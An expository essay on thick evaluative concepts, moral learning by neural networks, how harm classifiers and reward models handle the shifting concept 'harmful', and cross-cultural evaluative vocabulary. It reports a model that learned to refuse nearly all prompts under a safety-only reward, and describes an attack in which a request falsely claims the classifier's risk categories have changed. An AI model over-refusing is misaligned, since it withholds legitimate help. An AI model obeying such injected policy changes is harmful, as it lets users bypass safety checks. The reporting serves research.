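Elstein and Hurka argue that the descriptions of many virtues contain a second evaluation. They hold that a courageous act is a good act in which the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, to achieve something good enough to outweigh that harm, and that any act with this feature is good because of it. If a soldier crosses open ground under fire to save a regimental flag, people can agree about the distance, the gunfire and the flag, yet call him courageous or foolhardy depending on whether they think the flag is worth a life.

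Such analyses show that the disentangling argument refutes only the kind of split Hare proposed, in which the description fits exactly the same cases as the concept. Roberts concludes that the argument gives no general reason to think thick concepts are indivisible. This limit is important for the theory of meaning, but it matters less for a learner, because Blackburn, Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell that a person who knows only the descriptive part of the meaning will misapply the word.

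The two views differ over whether an outsider could, in principle, learn to apply "tactful". As Roberts reads Elstein and Hurka, some set of non-evaluative features may always make an act tactful, although the meaning of "tactful" does not specify that set. An outsider who looked at enough cases could in principle find it. On this account, a learner that can process millions of examples might succeed where a person would not. If tact is shapeless, there is no such set to find, however many examples the learner processes.

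### Evaluation as part of use

Blackburn and Väyrynen go further than Elstein and Hurka, holding that the evaluation is no part of a thick word's meaning. Väyrynen argues that it arises from the way people use the word. Some of his evidence is that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say not only "Isolde is chaste" but also "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Is Isolde chaste?" If the first sentence stated that Isolde's restraint is good, the denial and the question should not commit the speaker to that view, just as "Isolde isn't a doctor" does not commit the speaker to her being one. The approval seems to come with using the word, whether in an assertion, a denial or a question.

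The more common view is that the evaluation is part of the meaning. In its favour, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who says that mocking an insecure person for amusement is cruel but in no way bad. The remark sounds wrong, and a simple explanation is that its two halves contradict each other. Defenders of this view can also explain the evidence about "chaste" by saying that the word's meaning includes an evaluation and that using the word also conveys the speaker's endorsement of it. The linguistic evidence does not settle the matter.

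Väyrynen's discussion of shapelessness bears more directly on learning. In *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, his supplement to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that it may be impossible to say what all cases of pain in all sentient creatures have in common without using the concept of pain. Few people would conclude from this that "pain" is an evaluative word. So if Little cannot say what unites the kicked dog and the forgotten guest without using "cruel", that does not show that what unites them is evaluative. "Cruel" may be one of many words that cannot be defined in other terms.

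Väyrynen also explains the outsider's mistakes without mentioning values. Many ordinary words apply differently in different contexts. How painful an illness is depends on the intensity and duration of the pain, and on how much each matters to the conversation. Similarly, how offensive a remark has to be to count as rude may vary with the occasion, and "generous" may concern money, time or emotional support. An outsider with only a fixed definition will miss these shifts, but would have similar trouble with "painful". This is a good reason not to infer shapelessness from the lack of definitions, but it does not show that shapelessness is false, since either context-dependence or shapelessness could leave a concept without a definition.

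### The argument from finite learning

McDowell claims only that there need not be a non-evaluative pattern, whereas Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there has to be one. They begin with a person who changes their moral judgment of an act because of new descriptive information. The person judges the act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more lives were lost as a result.

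The main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith concerns how anyone learns a concept. A person meets only a limited number of examples, yet goes on to apply the concept to new cases. They argue that the best explanation is that the old and new cases share a pattern the person has picked up, though it may be enormously complex and the person may be unable to state it. Without a pattern, the examples would be no more help with new cases than past coin tosses are in predicting the next one.

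Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that cases can form a pattern without all sharing a single feature. Wittgenstein suggested that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities. Suppose there are only four games. The first has feature F1, the second has F1 and F2, the third has F2 and F3, and the fourth has only F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each has F1, F2 or F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern, and think that moral concepts could have a similar one.

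They add that predicates apply to things because of how those things are. If the acts called right shared no non-evaluative pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against both arguments. He does not try to prove that it is true. His replies are as follows:

- **Learnability.** Human minds are limited, so a pattern that people can learn should be short and clear. But nobody has produced a convincing short statement of what unites games, let alone right acts.
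- **Typical cases.** Eleanor Rosch's experiments found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds, which not every bird has.
- **Default rules.** A person who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Competence may consist in knowing such rules and when they fail.
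- **A shared way of life.** A Chinese observer may see an old man who dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents as showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch many such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why they count as pious.
- **Jade.** People apply "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Consistent use does not require a deep similarity.

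Tsu's point about learnability was stronger when humans were the only learners considered. A neural network can sort photographs of birds accurately using a function with millions of weights that nobody could state in a sentence. So if people can't put a pattern into words, that is weak evidence that a learner can't acquire it. Tsu's points about typical cases and default rules show that competence doesn't require a feature shared by every bird. But resemblance to a robin is itself descriptive, and a learner could use it to classify new animals. On these points, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a pattern.

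The filial piety case is more serious, because the observer has plenty of examples and still lacks the idea that groups them with other pious acts. If the observer later sees a son give up a career to care for his mother, knowing about costumes or dancing won't help them recognise this as filial piety. Tsu adds that any claim about similarity presupposes a way of measuring it. Jadeite and nephrite are very different to a chemist but may be similar to a jeweller.

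Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, their argument gives only limited assurance that a learner will apply a concept correctly in a new domain. It shows at most that there is a pattern across all the cases, and a narrow sample can also fit a simpler rule, as with the kitchen knives. A learner who sees only the first two of the four games, and some things that are not games, can fit the examples perfectly with the rule "has F1", which wrongly excludes the third and fourth games.

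### Guarini's network for moral cases

Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of the view that moral judgment does not depend on principles, suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without rules. Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion by training small networks to classify moral cases, and published an analysis of the results in 2013.

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier reads a case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 units that store the hidden units' previous values, and one output unit. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, and tested it on 267. The network learned faster when it received target verdicts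 while reading a case than when it received a verdict only at the end.

Guarini was especially interested in a pair of cases from a 1971 paper by Judith Thomson. In one, kidnappers connect a person to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use the person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, since in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Guarini labelled the training cases so that allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, but killing for the same purpose was not. There were four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network gave the expected verdict on all of them.

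Guarini then tested incomplete cases to see what each part contributed. The network classified the bare statement that Jack kills Jill as impermissible, although he had never trained it directly on such cases. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that killing counts against an act, that escape from a burden counts in its favour, and that the network weighs the two against each other. He calls these contributory standards. In the version he uses, context can change the size of a contribution but not its direction.

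He also used the 24 hidden units to measure which cases the network represented as similar. Their values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. He measured the distance from a case to a group of cases relative to the group's spread. For example, suppose a point is 6 units from the centre of a group with a typical spread of 3, and 4 units from the centre of a group with a typical spread of 1. It is two spreads from the first group and four from the second, so it counts as closer to the first. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's final output was "impermissible".

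Guarini gave the network no information about similarity, so it developed these groupings while learning to produce verdicts. He thinks something like this could explain how people find two cases alike but judge them differently. He acknowledges that the result depends on how distance is measured, which is the difficulty Tsu raised for Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

The experiment counts against Dancy's suggestion more than against McDowell. Verdicts that depend on separate contributions from killing, self-defence and revenge look more like the product of implicit standards than of judgment without any. An earlier paper by Guarini, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, raises the same doubt about Dancy and gives a central role to standards short enough for people to survey. The experiment is weaker evidence against McDowell because the network's inputs already sorted the facts into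 groupings such as revenge, the suffering of innocents and freedom from an imposed burden, which McDowell's outsider would have to find unaided. The test cases also recombined the acts, motives and consequences that the network was built to handle, so they could not show whether it would recognise a wrongful lie.

### Predictions for a learner trained on labelled examples

Suppose developers train a model to recognise cruelty, and every training example involves physical pain. The cruel examples include kicking a dog, and the examples that aren't cruel include performing a spinal tap. The developers then use the model on messages between schoolchildren, where the cruelty consists of taunts and deliberate exclusion.

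If Hare is right, some neutral description covers both the kicks and the taunts, and a model given varied enough examples should learn it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would also expect a pattern, but the physical examples alone may fit a much narrower one, such as injury without medical purpose. Both views imply that developers should collect more kinds of examples. On Elstein and Hurka's account, the model could learn the general type of act and still need people's evaluations to determine which acts of that type are bad. Blackburn's account predicts errors on exceptions that nobody has listed. On Väyrynen's account, "cruel" need not be harder to learn than "painful", though the model may go wrong when a new setting changes how much hurt is enough to count as cruel.

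McDowell's view gives the most pessimistic prediction for a model that relies on surface features. Examples of kicks, bruises and needles, however many, would not teach it to recognise a cruel party invitation list, because these cases share no relevant surface feature with the list. Adding taunts to the training data would help the model recognise taunts, but it would still fail on other unfamiliar forms of cruelty.

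However, developers build a reward model from a language model, so it does not start from surface features. The language model has already processed a vast amount of text in which people accuse each other of cruelty, make excuses, apologise and explain why a joke went too far. Such text connects kicking a dog with humiliating a classmate, because people condemn both for similar reasons. The model's position is therefore closer to that of Williams's anthropologist, who has listened to the community for years, than to that of McDowell's outsider. Williams required the anthropologist to grasp the point of a concept in imagination, but not to share the community's values. If a language model can do something equivalent, it could apply "cruel" to new cases even if cruelty is shapeless. Whether models do group cruel acts together in this way is an empirical question.

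McDowell thought that competence with a thick concept depends on shared interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous, and he might deny that anyone could acquire these from text. A large collection of text also includes writing from many communities, some of which use "lewd" as a serious criticism and others only as a joke. The model may have learned both uses, and the preference pairs may not show which one the raters had in mind.

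Researchers could test McDowell's claim by training two language models, one on ordinary text and one on text without evaluative talk, and then giving both the same examples of physical cruelty. If only the model trained on ordinary text then recognised cruelty in taunts and exclusions, the result would favour McDowell over Hare. It would not be decisive, because removing all praise, blame and apology from the text would also remove much of its information about what hurts people.

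## "Harmful": a concept whose boundary moves with setting, policy and time

Philosophers have found harm hard to define, even though it can seem more factual than cruelty or tact because it appears to depend only on whether someone ends up worse off. A rater who calls a piece of text harmful usually means something other than that it left someone worse off.

### Harm as being worse off

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, regardless of how well off they were before. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls it a main contender among theories of harm. Suppose an illness would reduce a patient's well-being from 70 out of 100 to 30, but a drug slows the illness, so well-being falls only to 50. The patient is worse off than before but 20 points better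 off than without the drug, so on this account the drug is a benefit.

The account has trouble with omissions. In an example by Ben Bradley, which *Harm* discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

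Pre-emption is another difficulty for this account. Suppose an assassin poisons a traveller's water, and a second assassin would have done so an hour later if the first had not. The first poisoning shortens the traveller's life by only an hour, so on this account the first assassin did hardly any harm. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that some philosophers have responded to this problem by suggesting that we give up the account, or even the notion of harm. Immerman instead defends a modified version of the account. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, replace it with one on which harm is a negative influence on well-being.

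Alastair Norcross takes the more radical view that an act can be worse than one alternative and better than another, with no further fact about whether it really harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) argues against him. The choice of alternative also matters when rating responses. A vague answer about chest pain is worse for the user than an instruction to call an ambulance, but better than false reassurance. In a preference pair, the other response is the alternative, but a harm classifier scores a single item, so its score depends on an assumed alternative.

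The counterfactual also matters for learning from data. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment. Drug A saves 30 of the others and hurts nobody. Drug B saves 40 of the others but kills 10 patients who would have survived untreated. Eighty patients survive with either drug, so survival counts alone do not show that drug B harmed anyone. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proves that any definition of harm based only on actual outcomes will miss harmful actions in some situations. It also shows that standard learning algorithms, which do not reason about counterfactuals, will pursue harmful policies after certain changes in the data.

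### What "harmful" means when said of a text

When a rater labels a chatbot's response, usually nobody has acted on it yet, so it has not made anyone worse off. "Harmful" here describes what the response tends to do, just as "poisonous" describes what a substance tends to do to those who swallow it. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Similarly, how harmful a response is depends on who is likely to read it and what they are likely to do with it. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue in *Safe for Whom?* that the harms of personal advice on health and finance depend on the user's circumstances.

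A rough measure of a text's harmfulness adds up the risk over types of reader:

risk = sum over reader types of (share of readers × probability that someone ends up worse off × how much worse off)

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how parody accounts of celebrities work, and 10 of them are planning a fraud. If one in five fraudsters succeeds because of the answer and would otherwise have failed, the answer leads to two frauds. On a forum where 500 of the 1,000 are planning a fraud, the same answer leads to 100 frauds.

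Both philosophical problems reappear here. If every fraudster would have found the same instructions on another website, the victims are no worse off because of the chatbot's answer, so on the counterfactual account it harmed nobody, though many raters would probably still call it harmful. If the chatbot refuses to answer a marketing student, the student is worse off than with an answer, so the account counts the refusal as a harm, even though safety labels normally treat refusals as harmless.

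How a reward treats refusals can greatly affect the trained model's behavior. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model received a reward of 1 when a harm classifier judged its output safe and 0 otherwise. A separate AI judge rated 47.5% of the model's responses as safe before this training and 99.7% afterwards, but the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful requests, so many of these refusals were appropriate. When the researchers added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing to the reward, the refusal rate was 5.3% and the safety rate was 86.5%.

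### How people's boundaries shift over time

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of psychology's concepts of harm. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept can widen horizontally to cover new kinds of case, as when researchers extended "bullying" from the schoolyard to online messages, or vertically to cover milder cases. Haslam did not regard all of this widening as a mistake, since it can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore. In 2023 Haslam and colleagues analysed decades of text and found that the words near "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe on average, the opposite of what vertical creep predicts.

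David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues produced a similar widening in the laboratory (*Science*, 2018). In their first experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% during the session. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect also occurred when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed their concept of blue.

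The researchers found the same pattern with evaluative judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to judge more of the neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants reviewed proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they began to reject more of the innocuous ones.

Later work has qualified these findings. In 2022 Levari argued that people judge each case partly by where it falls among the cases they have recently seen, and showed that changing the mix of cases could eliminate the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found in 2021 that the effect reversed when participants learned after each judgment whether they had been right, and they became less willing to label borderline items as the rare kind. Each experiment also lasted only a single session, so the results do not show that the same mechanism caused the changes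 Haslam described over decades.

Raters of chatbot responses may show the same effect. Suppose half the responses in the first batch contain threats or dangerous instructions, and after a round of training only 6% do. Raters who behave like Levari's participants would begin to mark curt replies or mild jokes as harmful. A model trained on these labels would make the next batch milder still, and the boundary could move again. Written definitions might slow this drift, although the participants' judgments drifted despite warnings. Developers could check for drift by repeating some early responses in every batch and seeing whether raters label them differently.

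Harm classifiers can also change with the mix of training examples. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, moving some borderline cases from "unsafe" to "safe". Levari's original participants shifted in the opposite direction, and those who received feedback behaved more like the classifier. Training resembles the feedback condition because it supplies the target label for every example. The comparison is tentative, since a later passage in the Qwen report describes a model trained with extra safe examples as stricter.

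### The same request in two contexts

The boundary can also move with the context of a request. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) takes 450 harmful-looking queries from an existing benchmark, SORRY-Bench, and gives each a safe and an unsafe context, making 900 items. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory from the study of privacy according to which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on things like who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. For example, a question about imitating a celebrity's account might come from a student on a marketing course or from someone planning a scam.

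About 21 crowdworkers judged each item, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Sun and colleagues chose that number by power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect an effect. They found that context significantly influenced the verdicts (p < 0.0001). If context made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 studies. With roughly 19,000 judgments, however, even a modest shift could produce a p-value this low, so it doesn't show how far the verdicts moved.

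Context makes no difference to the labels in one category, child-related crimes. According to the benchmark's code repository, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*, the researchers followed SORRY-Bench and labelled every item in this category as unsafe. Because the researchers set this rule themselves, the labels are not evidence that the crowdworkers ignored context in these cases. Such a rule can be reasonable even if some contexts are innocent, because believing a false story would do so much harm.

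The Stanford AIMS Lab compares the judgments of seven language models with the crowdworkers' majority verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority on 89.5% of items and GPT-4o on 77.8%. Sun and colleagues report notable mismatches in safe contexts, particularly for commercial models. Some disagreements may be on items that also divided the crowdworkers, since a majority verdict is the same whether they split 11 to 10 or all agreed.

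To study how chatbots answer, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, turned the benign contexts into statements of purpose for 398 of the queries. For each query, they listed the harmless information that the user would want, with an average of 18 items. Given only the query, 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information. With the purpose added, they supplied between about 25% and 72%. The models could therefore provide much of the information but left it out when the purpose was not stated.

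Including the user's purpose made answers more helpful but sometimes also more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of GPT-5-mini's answers rose only from 1.5 to 1.6, while that of Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 1.5 to 2.3. The researchers designed the stated purposes to be genuine, but in ordinary use a fraudster can also claim to be taking a marketing course.

### Guards and benchmarks with different policies

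A safety policy is a written account of what a service treats as unsafe. Developers of harm classifiers train them on data labelled under one policy and often test them on data labelled under another. Most of these tests report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe under the test's labels, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags:

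F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. The table gives scores from the Qwen Team's tests on two sets of user prompts, Aegis and OpenAI Moderation.

| Harm classifier | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, controversial cases count as unsafe | 90.8 | 68.3 |
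| Qwen3Guard-4B, controversial cases count as safe | 76.3 | 80.7 |

WildGuard does better on Aegis and ShieldGemma does better on OpenAI Moderation, so neither classifier is more accurate on both benchmarks. The Qwen Team attributes such reversals to inconsistent policies, since Aegis is stricter than OpenAI Moderation. It found that labels were less consistent for prompts than for responses, possibly because some benchmarks allow borderline prompts that the chatbot is expected to answer safely, while others require the classifier to block them at once.

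Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for cases whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Human annotators had supplied few such examples, so the researchers produced the labels automatically. They split the training data in two and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then classified the other half, and the researchers labelled an item "controversial" if the two results differed. An operator can later decide whether to block these items. The better choice depends on the benchmark, as the last two rows of the table show.

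The label therefore marks cases near the boundary of a single policy. An operator can use it to make the whole system stricter or looser, but not to make it stricter about sexual content and looser about discussion of self-harm. The operator also has to know which setting suits the service. Qwen3Guard's headline averages use whichever setting scored better on each benchmark, so they show how well it can perform when the operator has already chosen the right setting.

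Judges may also disagree for reasons other than policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines responses on which language models acting as annotators were almost evenly split. Some splits apparently came from mistakes, such as judging the unsafe prompt instead of the safe response. Others came from an unclear policy, as when a response declined to give the answer but explained how to search for it, or from differing values, such as views about sexual content. Only disagreements over values call for a "controversial" label. Clearer instructions could reduce the mistakes, and a more complete policy could settle the unclear cases.

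In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared harm classifiers across eight domains, including law, finance and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policies, then had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke the rules and similar examples that complied. They tested 19 classifiers, whose scores varied widely between domains. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored 90.4 on finance and 67.9 on the EU AI Act.

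Newer classifiers were not always better. LlamaGuard 2 had an F1 score of 47.8 on the EU AI Act rules, far above its successor. LlamaGuard 4 flagged only 3.8% of the examples that broke these rules. It may have misinterpreted the examples, or it may have interpreted them correctly but applied a policy under which breaking a data or transparency rule is not "harmful". The F1 score does not distinguish a failure of recognition from a difference in standard.

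### Giving the classifier the policy

An apparent solution is to include the policy in the classifier's input. The same item can then receive different verdicts under different policies without retraining. Three tests from 2026, two on images and one on text, examine whether classifiers adjust their verdicts to the policy they are given.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. In each pair, one image contained something harmful and the other was an edited version without it. Every image counted as safe under the most permissive policy, but 59% counted as unsafe under the strictest, including pictures of couples embracing. The researchers trained a model under one policy and tested it under all five, with the current policy in the prompt each time.

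After ordinary training on the permissive policy, the model labelled everything safe, so its F1 score was 0 under each of the other four. This is a weak test of policy reading, because a model trained only on the answer "safe" can fit its training data without using the image or the policy. Training on the strictest policy is more informative. It raised the score under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 and changed the scores under the middle three by less than four points. Accuracy under the most permissive policy fell from 47.5% to 40.7%. Piao and colleagues describe the losses under the two most permissive policies as severe, but the score under the second most permissive fell only from 20.6 to 19.2.

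*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether a verdict changes when it should. Its test has 2,000 items based on 265 images. For example, one nudity policy might allow exposed bodies in medical education, while a family service's policy would block them everywhere. The researchers paired items that had the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0% on this measure, and one that tosses a coin for each item averages 25%.

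GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised image guard, had an F1 score of 59.2 but got only 3.2% of the pairs right. A guard that blocks everything would have a higher F1 score, about 67, if half the correct verdicts were "unsafe". The best existing model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, got 50.6% of the pairs right, and a seven-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task got 72.1%.

Song and colleagues trained this model on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. Part of the loss is:

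pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and m is the margin by which the two scores should differ. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8, and training pushes the scores apart. Unlike preference pairs, which vary the response, these pairs vary the standard. Removing this part of the loss lowered the average F1 score from 76.9 to 59.2. Under policies absent from training, the model judged 69.9% of items correctly, compared with 90% for people.

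General-purpose language models also often fail to follow changed policies. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of user prompts. Removing the safety definition from the instructions hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had already learned a similar definition in training. The researchers then tried altered definitions. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even a request for self-harm support resources as unsafe. In a multilingual set of 779 prompts and completions, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average.

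To find out why, Alloula and colleagues divided the task into two steps. A judge first identifies a prompt's topic and severity, then applies the policy to that description. The researchers kept the rules the same but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often, although still less often than they should have. They could evidently identify much of the relevant content and follow much of the rule. When the label was "unsafe", they seem to have applied the standard they had learned in training, even though the instructions had redefined the word.

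Judges made better use of new facts when they had little prior knowledge. On 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while irrelevant explanations had little effect. Updating a judge's vocabulary through its input may therefore be easier than changing its standard.

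Even a classifier that follows its policy perfectly has to interpret the words in it. One policy that Piao and colleagues used prohibits material that damages social morale, and how a classifier interprets that phrase depends on its training. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by writing rules about listed features, such as whether an image shows a real weapon or has a medical setting. Three AI annotators were unanimous on 97.5% of these features. The method works for exceptions that someone thought to list, but if Little is right about cruelty, nobody could write a complete list of features for a rule against cruel messages. A policy for a whole service also leaves out facts about the person asking, such as whether they are in danger.

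Making a classifier more responsive to policies can also make it less secure. In one attack that Kang and colleagues tested, a harmful request includes a false notice that the risk categories have changed. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to incorrect information, and suggest that developers may have deliberately made specialised safety judges resist changes to their instructions. To be both adaptable and secure, a classifier would have to accept a new definition from the operator but reject the same words in a user's message.

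## How evaluative words vary across languages and cultures

A company that applies one safety policy in several countries needs a word for "harmful" in each language. Raters who work from the translations may disagree because the word in one language means something else, such as "rude", or because they apply different standards, as raters of "helpful" might in a hospital and on a public chatbot.

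People may also share the concept and the standard but disagree about the facts. Many Mongolians believe spirits own natural places, as Berniūnas (2019) explains in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Someone who believes this has a reason to think polluting a spring is disrespectful to its owner, while someone who doesn't may be just as strict about respecting owners but think the spring has no owner.

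### A shared contrast between good and bad

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that all languages share a small set of simple meanings. Her first list, in 1972, had 14, and the number stopped growing at 65 in 2014. The later lists include GOOD and BAD, written in capitals to mark them as meanings rather than English words. The method is reductive paraphrase, which Goddard describes in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages* as explaining a complex word by an exact paraphrase in simpler words. The meanings on the list are supposed to be those that can't be simplified further.

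If Wierzbicka is right, people can say in any language that something is good, but they may not call the same things good, and other evaluative words may not have exact translations. A thesis on value terms in fifteen languages, summarised in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for GOOD*, a bibliography of research in this tradition, concludes that "right" does not express a language-independent concept. Even the universality of BAD is disputed. According to *BAD as a semantic primitive* (1999), John Myhill argued that Biblical Hebrew has no word corresponding to "bad", and that the concept breaks down into simpler parts.

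The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked teenage boys in more than twenty language communities to rate common nouns on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak. The ratings varied mainly along three dimensions, which Osgood called evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation was usually the most important. Two communities can share the evaluation dimension and still put the same noun at opposite ends of it.

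A much larger comparison uses words with more than one meaning. Persian has one word, *ænduh*, for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. Linguists call this colexification, and it often arises when speakers find two concepts similar. Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), collected such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they built a network linking the concepts that share words, and divided it into clusters.

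The clusters of emotion concepts differed widely between language families. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means the similarity expected by chance, pairs of families averaged 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts. "Anger" was close to "envy" in one family, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in another.

Jackson and colleagues then tested which qualities of an emotion best predicted its cluster, using ratings of the concepts from 200 people online. The best predictor was valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyse, and physiological activation in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions rarely shared a cluster, although some Austronesian languages have one word for pity and love. So a word for an unpleasant emotion will probably stay unpleasant in translation, but its exact meaning is much less likely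 to stay the same.

### Cooperative acts in 60 societies

These studies concern words and concepts, and do not show whether people in different societies approve of the same acts. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think well of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respect for property.

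The researchers searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the main regions of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They made 962 such observations, and the behaviour was presented as good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open stealing as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

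This is good evidence against the view that moral standards vary without limit, but the method favoured positive results. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. "Loyalty" is a thick term that praises what it describes, so a passage coded as approval could reflect the anthropologist's choice of word more than the judgment of the people being described. The evidence was also incomplete, covering an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society.

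Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to search for words associated with the seven behaviours. They checked this method against the earlier hand-coding. They again found most of the behaviours in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people made a living. Because the computer also worked from anthropologists' descriptions, the larger sample does not remove the problem with words like "loyalty".

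Both studies examine whether people value each behaviour, but not how much. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the values conflicted, and in nine of these the conflict was between helping family and helping the group. Two societies could approve of both and still disagree about an official who gives a job to a cousin, because they weigh the two values differently.

### Translating "immoral"

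Chinese dictionaries translate "immoral" as *bu daode*. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode*. All 31 students in a second group chose it over a word closer to "evil". The researchers then studied how people use "immoral" and *bu daode*.

Researchers first asked students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common answers in both Western samples but almost never appeared in the Chinese ones, while spitting in the street showed the opposite pattern. To check whether killing had simply not come to mind in China, the researchers gave new participants a list of 26 behaviours and asked whether each was immoral, wrong but not best described as immoral, or not wrong at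 all. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral and only 42% called killing a person immoral. Among Westerners, the figures were 11% and 81%.

The other 58% of the Beijing students all described killing as "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may consider killing a matter for the law and too extreme for *daode*, which in the Confucian tradition concerns cultivating character through everyday conduct.

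In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. The table shows how strongly the average ratings correlated with the share of people who called a behaviour immoral. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Participants | Correlation of "immoral" with harmfulness | Correlation of "immoral" with incivility |
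|---|---|---|
| American | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | 0.27 | 0.83 |

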